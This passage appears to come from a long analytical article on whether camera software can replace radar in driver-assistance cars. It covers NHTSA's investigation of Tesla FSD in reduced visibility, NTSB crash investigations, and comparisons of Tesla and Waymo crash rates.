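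Ordinary driving is also unlikely to reveal rare failures. If a radar prevents a crash on one trip in 10,000, a tester who drives 1,000 trips has about a 10% chance of encountering such a case. Testers can stage rare hazards, as Dongchedi did with the boar, but only the ones they think of.

A test result also applies only to the software that was in the car that day. Lambertenghi and colleagues cut failures from 11 in 12 runs to none by retraining the network, without changing the car or its camera. An update can also make performance worse. *High-Speed FCW & AEB Testing of Tesla Model 3's Across Software Updates* (2025) reports 148 tests of collision warnings and automatic braking on five cars over four calendar years. Testing all five cars once a year at each of the study's seven speeds, by day and by night, would take 280 runs over those four years, and carmakers often release several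 updates a year.

A carmaker could check each update more cheaply by replaying recorded drives with and without the removed sensor's data. But the Passat experiments show that tests on recordings predict failures on the road only moderately well. The carmaker would also have to keep some test cars with the old sensor, to make new recordings and to drive in bad weather after each major update.

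## Replacing the lost sensor with software that checks the cameras

When Tesla began moving to cameras alone in mid-2021, it also added software meant to detect when the camera images are no longer clear enough and warn the driver. Engineers call this degradation detection. It matters most in a car without radar, because once the cameras fail, the driver is the only backup and may not know it. The US regulator NHTSA has been investigating since 2024 whether Tesla's software gives that warning in time.

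### Recognizing that an image is missing something

A car with radar can check its cameras against an independent sensor. If the radar detects a vehicle 60 meters ahead and the image shows only gray, the mismatch is evidence that the image is unreliable. Without radar, the software has to determine from the image alone that something is missing.

Some faults are easy to recognize. Mud on a lens makes a blur that stays in one place while the scene moves, and direct sun pushes a patch of pixels to their maximum value. Fog and dust are harder to recognize because they remove contrast gradually. A road where haze hides a car can look much like an empty road in the same haze. Comparing images from overlapping cameras helps detect a dirty lens but not fog, which affects all the cameras.

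A common solution is to train a classifier, a network that sorts images into categories, on examples labeled "clear" or "degraded". The classifier gives each new image a score, and the car warns the driver if the score passes a threshold. But the classifier uses the same pixels as the driving network. If engineers also train both networks on recordings from the same fleet, both will get little training on conditions that are rare in those recordings.

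Suppose a car encounters 1,000 scenes with poor visibility, 900 of a kind common in the training data and 100 of a rare kind. The classifier flags 99% of the common scenes and 20% of the rare ones, or 91% overall. The driving network loses track of the vehicle ahead in 5% of the common scenes and half of the rare ones, or 95 scenes in all. The driver needs a warning in those 95 scenes, but the classifier flags only about 55 of them, or 57%.

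This weakness has already appeared in two other places. The network that Tao and colleagues built to weight sensors by their condition reacted strongly to a dead camera but hardly at all to a shift in colors. In two of the Smart Summon crashes, Tesla's software failed to detect snow on the forward cameras.

Engineers can lower the threshold to catch more bad scenes, but this also causes more false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving. A check that catches 95% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the others gives more than ten false warnings for every correct one. Drivers who get a false warning about every 100 minutes will probably start to ignore the warnings.

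The warning also has to come early. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 0.7 g, needs about 118 meters and six seconds to stop from 70 mph. If the warning comes one second before impact, the driver will not have started braking when the car hits.

### Four crashes and a preliminary evaluation

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE24031, into Full Self-Driving (FSD) on October 17, 2024. FSD is a Tesla driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and follows a route under the driver's supervision. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or a similar condition reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury. The investigation covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars.

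The pedestrian died on November 28, 2023. According to a Reuters story copied to a Cybertruck owners' forum, the crash happened in Rimrock, Arizona, and the car was a 2021 Model Y. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, under a standing order that requires companies to report certain crashes involving automation. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to its degradation detection.

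NHTSA gives these dates in its closing summary of the first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), but does not explain the delay. The reporting deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash. The summary does not give that day, so the dates alone don't prove that Tesla broke the rule. They suggest that the crash prompted the update.

NHTSA sent Tesla its first questions in November 2024, in *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). The agency wrote that the drivers may not have known they were responsible for deciding where and when to use FSD. For each crash, it asked how many visibility alerts the car had issued during that drive and how long before impact the last one came.

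NHTSA attached an email it had sent Tesla that May about the company's advertising. According to EnergyCapitalHTX's *US safety agency pressures Texas-based Tesla over full self-driving claims, crash concerns*, the agency objected that Tesla was telling the public its cars could drive themselves, while stating in its manuals and its briefings to NHTSA that a human had to supervise.

At that stage, NHTSA defined the possible defect broadly, as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to" reduced visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed the definition to cases where degradation detection fails to recognize reduced visibility and warn the driver. Under the narrower definition, Tesla might fix the defect with better detection and earlier warnings, without putting radar back.

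The case also leaves out much bad-weather driving. NHTSA counts only conditions that the car cannot clear for itself, which excludes conditions such as ordinary rain, which wipers can clear, and darkness, which headlights can overcome.

### What NHTSA had found by March 2026

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to Electrek, NHTSA ends this stage by either dropping the case or seeking a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars, including models from 2025 and 2026. NHTSA had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. It learned of two of the crashes from Tesla and the rest from reports under the standing order or from the press.

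In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that were impairing its cameras, or did not warn the driver until just before impact. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

So the driving software and the software checking it failed together, as they would if both had trouble with the same scenes. But NHTSA can't tell from crashes alone how often this happens, because when a warning works, the driver takes over and there is usually no crash to report. Even a check that missed only one dangerous scene in 1,000 would look unreliable if judged only by crashes. To estimate how often the check fails, NHTSA would also need to know how often it gave a timely warning.

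Tesla itself concluded that the update it began in June 2024 "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is weaker than saying the update would have prevented them, and it implies that the other six would have happened anyway. Three out of nine is a poor result, because an update should do well on the crashes that prompted it.

The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling had kept it from uniformly identifying and analyzing crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. NHTSA has not published how Tesla searches for relevant crashes, but if Tesla uses the car's own visibility alerts, it will also miss crashes in which the software failed to detect the fog.

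NHTSA has examined more incidents than it has counted. It asked Tesla for data on 22 incidents in December 2025, according to Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), and on eight more in March 2026, according to a second *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026). Some of these may be unrelated to visibility.

The upgrade also extended the agency's concern to Tesla's newer software. In the opening summary of the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the available data raise concerns about degradation detection "both as originally deployed and later updated". The agency did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It planned to analyze six recent incidents that might be related.

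This evidence does not show that radar would have prevented the crashes. Radar works better than cameras in glare, fog and dust, but Tesla's old unit had trouble with stopped vehicles, and NHTSA has not said whether the vehicles that FSD missed were moving. The nine crashes also cannot be used to compare cars with and without radar. The investigation includes cars from as early as 2016, many of which Tesla built with radar, but NHTSA describes FSD as relying only on cameras.

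### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA sent Tesla 24 more requests on July 2, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Several were for the measurements an outsider would need to judge whether software had adequately replaced the radar.

The best-known request concerns "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had given NHTSA during the first stage. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The agency asked for the related emails and meeting notes, the technical reports and test records behind the document, and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes. The document is unpublished, and its title doesn't show what Tesla tested or found. The test records may matter more than the document, because NHTSA could use them to check the document's conclusions.

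NHTSA also asked for any tests that Tesla ran in reduced visibility before or after the 2021 change to cameras, along with any comparisons between versions or configurations. This less noticed request may be just as important, because the response should show whether Tesla tested the same software with and without radar in fog and, if so, what it found. Tesla's public case for removing radar doesn't include that comparison.

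NHTSA also asked how far away the system can detect and classify an object, and how accurately it measures relative speed, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. These distances determine how fast the car can safely drive. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 0.7 g can stop within 60 meters only from speeds below about 57 mph. If that car drives at 70 mph in fog and can detect vehicles only within 60 meters, it will hit a stopped one even if nothing malfunctions.

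For each kind of reduced visibility, such as fog or glare, Tesla must give NHTSA three times: from when the condition first comes into view until the system recognizes it, from then until the system alerts the driver, and from the alert until FSD switches off. A slow classifier and a slow alert can leave the driver with equally little time, but they need different fixes. Tesla must also describe any conditions its system cannot recognize.

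In two requests, NHTSA asked about programs called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asked how many degraded scenes each one caught and missed, how many clear scenes it flagged by mistake, and how many it correctly left alone. All four counts are necessary because overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a program detects a rare condition. If visibility is dangerous in one minute out of 1,000, a program that never warns anyone is 99.9% accurate.

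NHTSA also wants each program's threshold and the number of training and test examples that resemble the crashes. If few examples showed dust, for instance, a good overall score would be weak evidence that the program can recognize it. For every condition that triggers a warning, Tesla must supply ten randomly selected training examples so the agency can judge whether they resemble the crash scenes.

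In another request, NHTSA asked whether updates since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility caused the cars to miss more real hazards. NHTSA announced the end of its phantom-braking investigation on the same day, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla's answer could help show whether the decline in phantom braking came with more missed hazards, at least in glare, fog and dust.

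In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why it made the change and requested any studies of how it affected drivers' ability to recognize the danger and take over. A driver looking away from the screen can hear a chime but may miss a silent yellow message, and FSD makes it easier to look away. There could be a good reason for the change, since people learn to ignore frequent loud alarms about harmless conditions. NHTSA did not say whether the change was part of the update that Tesla began after reporting the fatal crash.

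In the letter, NHTSA also quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes these statements has little reason to take over when fog appears. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had emailed Tesla the year before with a similar concern, that a new function might encourage drowsy people to use FSD. A drowsy driver is a poor backup for cameras that have stopped working, particularly if the warning is silent.

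### Direct photon counting

According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla told investors on an April 2025 earnings call that its "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare.

A camera's image processor normally produces a picture suited to human eyes and may discard detail in the brightest and darkest areas. Tesla has described photon counting as a method in which the driving network skips this processing and works from the camera sensor's raw measurements.

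Suppose a chip records brightness on a scale from 0 to 4,095, and the processor turns everything above 2,500 into pure white. A truck at 3,000 against a sky at 3,200 disappears from the processed picture, but the raw data still contains the difference, so photon counting can recover the truck. If the sun pushes both the truck and the sky to 4,095, their raw values are identical and no software can separate them, though a shorter exposure might if the camera takes one. Photon counting can therefore solve glare problems caused by processing, but not those caused by saturated pixels or by light scattering inside the lens.

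Software that checks the cameras should help much less in fog or dust, because the image loses contrast before the light reaches the camera. In a standard model, the contrast between an object and its background falls with distance d as e^(−βd), where β measures the thickness of the fog. When β is 0.03 per meter, which means visibility of about 100 meters, a car 100 meters away keeps 5% of its contrast and a car 150 meters away keeps about 1%.

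If raw data let the network work with half as much contrast, it could detect the car only about 23 meters farther away, since ln(2)/0.03 is 23. A second halving would add another 23 meters but would be harder to achieve, because light arrives with random variation and a pixel has to collect four times as much light to halve the relative noise. Mud or snow on the lens is worse because it stops the light from reaching the chip.

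Photon counting also uses the same cameras, so it improves an existing channel without adding an independent one. It could even interfere with the degradation check if Tesla trained that check on processed images or tuned its threshold for a driving network that used them. NHTSA asked whether Tesla had adjusted the thresholds of the two failsafe programs because of photon counting.

In the July letter, NHTSA also asks for a technical description of the software, test results in reduced visibility, and a list of the cars and software versions that use the method. For each crash, the agency asks whether the car had the method and whether the method would have helped. Those answers would be much better evidence than the claim on the earnings call, though they would still rely on Tesla's own analysis.

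### Tesla's answers and the state of the case

Tesla has said little publicly about the alleged defect. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Intensified US Safety Probe Over ‘Full-Self Driving’* (2026) reports that the company did not immediately respond to questions about the March upgrade. In its known statements, Tesla has mostly told drivers they must supervise FSD, claimed that photon counting deals with glare, and estimated that the update might have affected three of the crashes.

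Much of the rest is confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (December 2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently. It argued that competitors could use the information to improve their own vehicles and that "nefarious actors" could use it to smear the brand. A later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Tesla may have legitimate trade secrets to protect, but outsiders most need the counts of missed and false warnings, which may never become public.

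Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12, 2026, with penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to respond fully. A week before the deadline, Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, and NHTSA agreed the next day. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moves those answers to September 23. The delayed answers include those on "Radar Saves Us", tests from around the 2021 change, photon counting, the details of each crash and reducing false braking. The answers on detection distances, the alert change and the two failsafe programs were still due in August.

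The investigation appears to be still open in early December 2026, with no recall announced. The most recent account, *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), is an AI-generated article published on the Chinese site Sina on December 5. It describes the investigation without mentioning a recall or a closure, which is weak evidence that neither has happened.

Software updates do not settle whether there should be a recall. NHTSA asked Tesla to state whether it intends to file a recall for each change related to the alleged defect and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons. One of those changes, in FSD version 13.2.1 from December 2024, improved how the car cleans a blocked camera.

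试驾备忘录 also reports that FSD V15, released in November 2026, changes how the car controls its speed in bad weather. Adjusting speed is a sensible response to the limits of cameras in fog. If a car can detect vehicles only 60 meters ahead, slowing from 70 mph to 50 lets it stop in time even though its cameras see no farther. But the car must first recognize that visibility is poor, so it still needs reliable degradation detection. As evidence that V15 works, the article offers an owner's account of driving in fog, which Musk endorsed, but it gives no crash rates or test results.

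## Crashes of vehicles that had several kinds of sensor

Several cars with more than one kind of sensor have hit large objects in plain view, which suggests that extra kinds of sensor aren't enough to prevent crashes. The most detailed accounts come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that determines the causes of crashes and recommends changes but, unlike NHTSA, can't order a recall.

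In most of these crashes, the car had a sensor that could probably have detected the obstacle. But the software ignored what the sensor measured, or engineers had not allowed that sensor to trigger the brakes by itself.

### Williston: a truck crossing the road

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove under a semitrailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. The Tesla's driver died. Autopilot combined data from optical, radar and ultrasonic sensors, according to Electronic Design.

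The weather was clear and the sun was high behind the car. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017) estimates that the truck should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds, or about 230 meters at the car's set speed of 74 mph. The NTSB found no record that the car identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The car gave no warning and did not brake.

Tesla's automatic braking worked only if the camera and the radar agreed. The camera's software was trained to recognize vehicles mainly from images of their rear ends, so it did not recognize the side of a trailer as a target. The radar was designed to detect vehicles traveling in the same direction as the Tesla. A truck crossing at a right angle moves neither toward the car nor away from it, so its Doppler shift looks like that of a bridge or a sign.

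The two sensors relied on different physics, but engineers had designed both to prevent rear-end collisions, so neither handled crossing traffic well. The agreement rule made this worse, because the radar could prevent braking when the camera raised a false alarm but could not make the car brake when the camera missed something.

NHTSA found no defect, because the industry's automatic braking could not handle crossing traffic. It asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers, and none of their systems through model year 2016 were designed to brake for crossing vehicles. In NHTSA's track tests, a Mercedes C300 was no better than the Tesla at braking for them.

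The driver was a poor backup for Autopilot, which was active for 37 minutes of his trip. The NTSB reports that the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time.

### Mountain View: the end of a barrier

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot steered into the paved triangle between a highway and its exit lane in Mountain View, California. It hit a damaged crash attenuator, a cushion at the end of a concrete barrier, at about 71 mph, and the driver died. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* says that Autopilot steered there because of "system limitations" and that the driver failed to respond because of overreliance on Autopilot and distraction, likely from a phone game.

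This car also had radar. Radar can't detect painted lane lines, so it could not have corrected the steering, but it might have triggered the brakes. Investigators found that the collision-avoidance systems were not designed to detect an attenuator and did not detect this one. An attenuator contains a lot of metal, so the radar probably received an echo, but the agency's summary includes no radar readings to confirm this.

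The NTSB then asked NHTSA to test collision avoidance systems against traffic hardware and crossing vehicles, the kinds of obstacles hit in the Mountain View and Williston crashes. NHTSA (2020) responded in a letter.

### Why software ignores stationary radar echoes

Automotive radar has trouble telling a stopped truck from an overpass, as Tesla found, so software often discounts echoes from stationary objects, which it recognizes because they approach at the car's own speed.

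The problem grows with speed because the car has to decide whether to brake from farther away. A car braking gently from 70 mph, at 0.3 g, needs about 166 meters to stop. At that distance, a lane 3.7 meters wide spans only 1.3 degrees, and a bridge 4.5 meters above the radar appears 1.6 degrees higher than the road ahead. From 45 mph, the car needs 69 meters, and at that distance both angles are more than twice as large.

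Harmless stationary objects also far outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a car passes five signs, bridges or barriers per mile and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 5,000 miles. It then passes 25,000 harmless objects for every dangerous one. If the software mistakes one in 1,000 of the harmless objects for an obstacle, the car brakes unnecessarily 25 times for every real emergency.

Ford designed the adaptive cruise control on its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Ford told the agency it was worried about false alarms and about how sudden braking would affect surrounding traffic. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit. BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system, uses this cruise control and lets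 drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 80 mph.

Ford counts a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never classified it as moving. The cruise control can still respond to a car that brakes to a stop while the sensors are tracking it. The rule excludes from that response vehicles that had already stopped when the sensors first detected them. These vehicles, such as a broken-down car at night, are also the most likely to surprise a driver.

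A radar used this way can still help with a slow truck in fog, because the truck is moving. But above a speed set in the software, the cruise control has no radar backup for responding to a vehicle that has already stopped. Automatic emergency braking may still respond, but on the Mach-E it requires high confidence from the combined camera and radar data. A carmaker that removes such a radar therefore loses less protection against stopped vehicles than one would expect from the sensor list.

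### San Antonio and Philadelphia: stopped cars at night

In early 2024, two Mach-Es using hands-free BlueCruise hit stopped vehicles on highways eight days apart, killing three people. Each car had a forward camera, a mid-range front radar and four short-range radars at its corners. Neither car braked before impact.

In San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, the Ford hit a stopped Honda at about 75 mph. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in clear view for about 12 seconds. The driver was mostly looking at the navigation screen. The car's automatic braking system was switched on but never requested braking. The module that should have stored the sensors' detections saved nothing from the crash, so investigators could not tell whether the radar had detected the Honda.

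The car in the March 3 crash in Philadelphia did save its data. It was traveling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone toward a stopped Hyundai Elantra. Two seconds before impact, the combined camera and radar output showed a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra. It then showed no vehicle until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it showed a stationary one 15 meters ahead. The software gave this detection a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5.

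The camera system never detected a threat, so the NTSB believes the late detection most likely came from the radar. A radar signal alone may not have been enough to make the software brake.

Letting the radar brake alone at that point would have done little, because even instant braking at 1 g removes less than 9 mph in 0.4 seconds. The late detection mattered more than the agreement rule. But the module records only what the software selects as the vehicle ahead, not every radar echo, so the saved data can't show whether the radar picked up the Elantra earlier and the software rejected the echo.

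Braking too late to avoid a crash can still prevent serious injuries. The NTSB calculates that a car traveling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it started braking hard 146 feet (45 meters) away. It cites research putting the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. So a reliable detection at 45 meters, three times the distance at which the Philadelphia car registered the Elantra, could have saved lives.

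The agency concluded that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of Ford's collision avoidance. Ford said it would not expect current systems that combine radar and cameras to brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions. The Mach-E had done well in official tests, but the US government's test of automatic braking for a stopped vehicle went only to 25 mph and Euro NCAP's to about 50 mph.

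Both drivers also failed as backups. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and was probably using her phone. She held it near the top of the steering wheel, where the car's monitoring camera registered her as looking at the road.

### Tempe: a pedestrian detected 5.6 seconds early

Uber's test car, a Volvo XC90, had more kinds of sensor than the Teslas or the Fords. Just Auto lists forward- and side-facing cameras, radars and lidar, all added to the Volvo. On the night of March 18, 2018, the car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

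The radar detected Herzberg first, about 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle, according to Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn’t Designed to See Jaywalkers*. At 45 mph, the car was then about 113 meters away. Stopping from that speed at 0.7 g takes about 30 meters, so the car could have stopped in time even if it had started braking four seconds after the detection.

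The software changed its classification of Herzberg several times. *Blind Spot*, a secondary account of the crash, explains that the software reset its tracking with each change. Software can calculate a pedestrian's direction by comparing her successive positions, but if it treats each position as a new object, it has no earlier position to compare. The software therefore did not recognize that Herzberg was moving into the car's path.

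With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around an obstacle it had classified as stationary. The lidar then detected a moving bicycle on a collision course, which made that plan useless. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before emergency maneuvers, to avoid reacting to false alarms. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) adds that the system was designed not to use emergency braking if it could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to brake in that case. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

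The operator looked up from her phone about one second before impact. Fortune (2019) reports that she had been watching a video and that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced its crews from two operators to one.

The Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking could have served as a separate safeguard, but Uber had deactivated both. The company said Volvo's braking system was incompatible with its own at the time, Streetsblog USA reports. The NTSB found that turning these systems off without fully replacing them had "removed a layer of safety redundancy". Uber later made them available while its own system was driving.

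Uber also told investigators that its later software would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. A company can easily tune software to handle a crash it has already studied, so this is weak evidence of how the new version would respond to other pedestrians. But it supports the view that the sensors had provided enough information in time.

### Waymo's recalls over poles, gates and chains

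Waymo's driverless cars use cameras, radar and lidar, and they too have hit stationary objects. In June 2024 Waymo recalled the software on 672 cars after one hit a wooden utility pole at low speed in a Phoenix alley. The software had assigned the pole a low damage score, which understated the harm of hitting it. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 cars over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

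The pole crash was a failure of judgment, since the car had to detect the pole to score it. The causes of the barrier crashes are less clear. The cars may not have detected some of the chains, because a thin chain returns few lidar points and may be hard to see in an image. But a closed gate is much easier for all three kinds of sensor to detect. In both recalls, Waymo installed new software and did not add a sensor.

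### Sorting the causes

A car can fail to avoid an obstacle because no sensor picked it up, because the software discarded the reading, or because the software kept the reading but braked too late or not at all. In every crash with a person at the wheel as a backup, that person also failed to prevent it.

| Crash | What the car detected | Failure in the car | Could another kind of sensor have helped? |
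|---|---|---|---|
| Williston | No record of the truck | Not sensed or discarded | Probably, with authority to brake |
| Mountain View | Did not identify the attenuator | Probably discarded | Possibly, with authority to brake |
| San Antonio | Not recorded | Unknown | Probably, with authority to brake |
| Philadelphia | Stopped car, 0.4 seconds before impact | Sensed late or discarded earlier, then not acted on | Possibly |
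| Tempe | Pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact | Sensed but not acted on | No |
| Waymo, pole | The pole | Sensed but not acted on | No |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Unclear | Probably mixed | Perhaps for thin chains |

Lidar is the additional sensor most likely to have helped in the first four crashes. It measures height and position much more finely than the radars on those cars, so it can distinguish a trailer or a stopped car from a bridge, and it works at night. Its range is a concern, since a car at 74 mph needs about 80 meters to stop even when braking at 0.7 g. The lidar detector that Cao and colleagues tested missed most objects beyond 50 meters, though a whole car straight ahead should be easier to detect than many of those. It is less clear that lidar would have helped in the Philadelphia crash, because another car may have blocked the view until shortly before impact.

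An extra sensor would have helped only if the software let it trigger the brakes. Under Tesla's 2016 rule, adding a lidar would have made no difference in the Williston crash if the lidar also had to agree with the camera before the car braked.

Better camera software might also have prevented some of these crashes. A network trained on the sides of trailers could have recognized the truck at Williston, which supports Tesla's view that improving the cameras can matter more than keeping the radar. However, investigators did not list fog or glare as a cause of any of these crashes, so the crashes provide little evidence about the conditions in which a radar is most useful, such as the low visibility in the crashes that NHTSA is investigating.

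### Prevented crashes leave no file

Crash investigations give a biased picture of a second sensor's value, as they do of Tesla's visibility warnings. Suppose the cameras on a fleet of cars miss 100 hazards, the radar catches 90 of them, and the other ten become crashes. Investigators who study those ten crashes will find a working radar that failed to help every time, although the radar prevented 90% of the crashes that would have happened without it.

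Crashes can go unreported. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the driver-assistance incidents that carmakers reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2025. The NTSB doubts that differences in sensors and performance explain such a large gap. It notes that Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars transmitted, while Ford had not designed its data collection to find such crashes. Counting these reports by type of sensor would therefore partly measure how well each company detects crashes involving its cars.

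Some prevented crashes leave records. Ford's modules, for example, are designed to save one when automatic braking engages, even if the car hits nothing. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require carmakers to record how their driver-assistance systems operate. If those records showed which sensor first detected each hazard, engineers could count the crashes that radar prevented and the false alarms it caused.

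Studies of whole fleets can also capture prevented crashes. NHTSA's Williston report cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, that automatic emergency braking would reduce rear-end crashes by 40%. Carmakers have built such systems with radar, cameras or both, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from having a second kind of sensor.

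## Comparing crash rates of camera-only and multi-sensor fleets

A fleet's crash rate reflects the crashes its vehicles avoid, which crash investigations miss. Tesla and Waymo both publish crash rates and compare them with those of human drivers. Waymo's figures are much more reliable than Tesla's, but neither company's figures show how much its sensors affect its crash rate.

### Tesla's claim of ten times fewer crashes

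In July 2025 Tesla's chief financial officer told investors that a car on FSD was ten times safer, based on company figures in which Teslas using FSD or Autopilot went ten times as far between crashes as the average American driver. Reuters found in May 2026 that Tesla had compared two different kinds of crash. For its own cars, Tesla counted only crashes that set off an airbag. For the average driver, it used federal data on crashes after which a vehicle was towed, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag.

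Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, redid the comparison for Reuters using the airbag crashes in the same federal data. He found that the Teslas went about three times as far between crashes, rather than ten times as far.

In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation and lowered its claim to seven times, or about 85% fewer crashes, but kept the mismatch. If the mismatch still inflates the figure about threefold, the like-for-like figure is about 2.3 times.

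That figure still needs correcting for the age of the cars. According to Reuters, the average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, and newer cars of all makes have better safety features. Insurance data give a rough idea of how much this matters. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent models, it had 86% and 90% fewer. These percentages imply that drivers of recent models had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Age therefore does bias the comparison, though probably only modestly.

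Drivers also use FSD mostly on highways, where cars crash less often per mile. City streets made up 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company. If city streets had three times as many airbag crashes per mile as highways, and the average driver drove 65% of their miles in cities, a driver of average ability who drove only 36% there would go 34% farther between such crashes.

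Correcting the 2.3 for both age and roads reduces it to about 1.4 to 1.5. The road figures are partly invented, so this range is only an indication of how much of Tesla's claim might remain. Tesla owners may also differ from other drivers, and they can switch FSD off when traffic gets difficult.

Tesla may also miss some crashes. It counts a crash only if FSD was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, while NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes control ten seconds before a crash, Tesla leaves the crash out and NHTSA includes it. This probably affects few crashes, since most failed takeovers end sooner. Lost data could matter more, because the crashes most likely to go missing are some of the worst. In a letter to NHTSA published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators point out that Tesla gets no automatic report of a crash severe enough to disable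 the car's communications.

Even a perfect count of crashes would not show how well the cameras work, because a driver supervises every car in these figures. Suppose FSD makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99% of these errors. The fleet then has one crash per million miles. It would have the same crash rate if FSD made a tenth as many errors but drivers caught only 90% of them because they had learned to trust it.

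### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

Waymo's cars have no driver, which removes that problem. To build its human benchmark, the company starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road it uses, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes to allow for the 32% not reported to police.

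Waymo compares crashed vehicles per mile, not crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts a crash whenever one of its own cars is involved, so comparing its rate with crashes per mile would make its cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

The most recent peer-reviewed results come from a Waymo study of 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%), and the rate of intersection crashes that set off an airbag was 91% lower (76 to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles or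 a single vehicle were also significantly less common. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

Waymo has since extended the same method to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with an injury, 82% fewer with an airbag deployment and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The last figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 predicted by the benchmark. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

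| Type of injury crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side to side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

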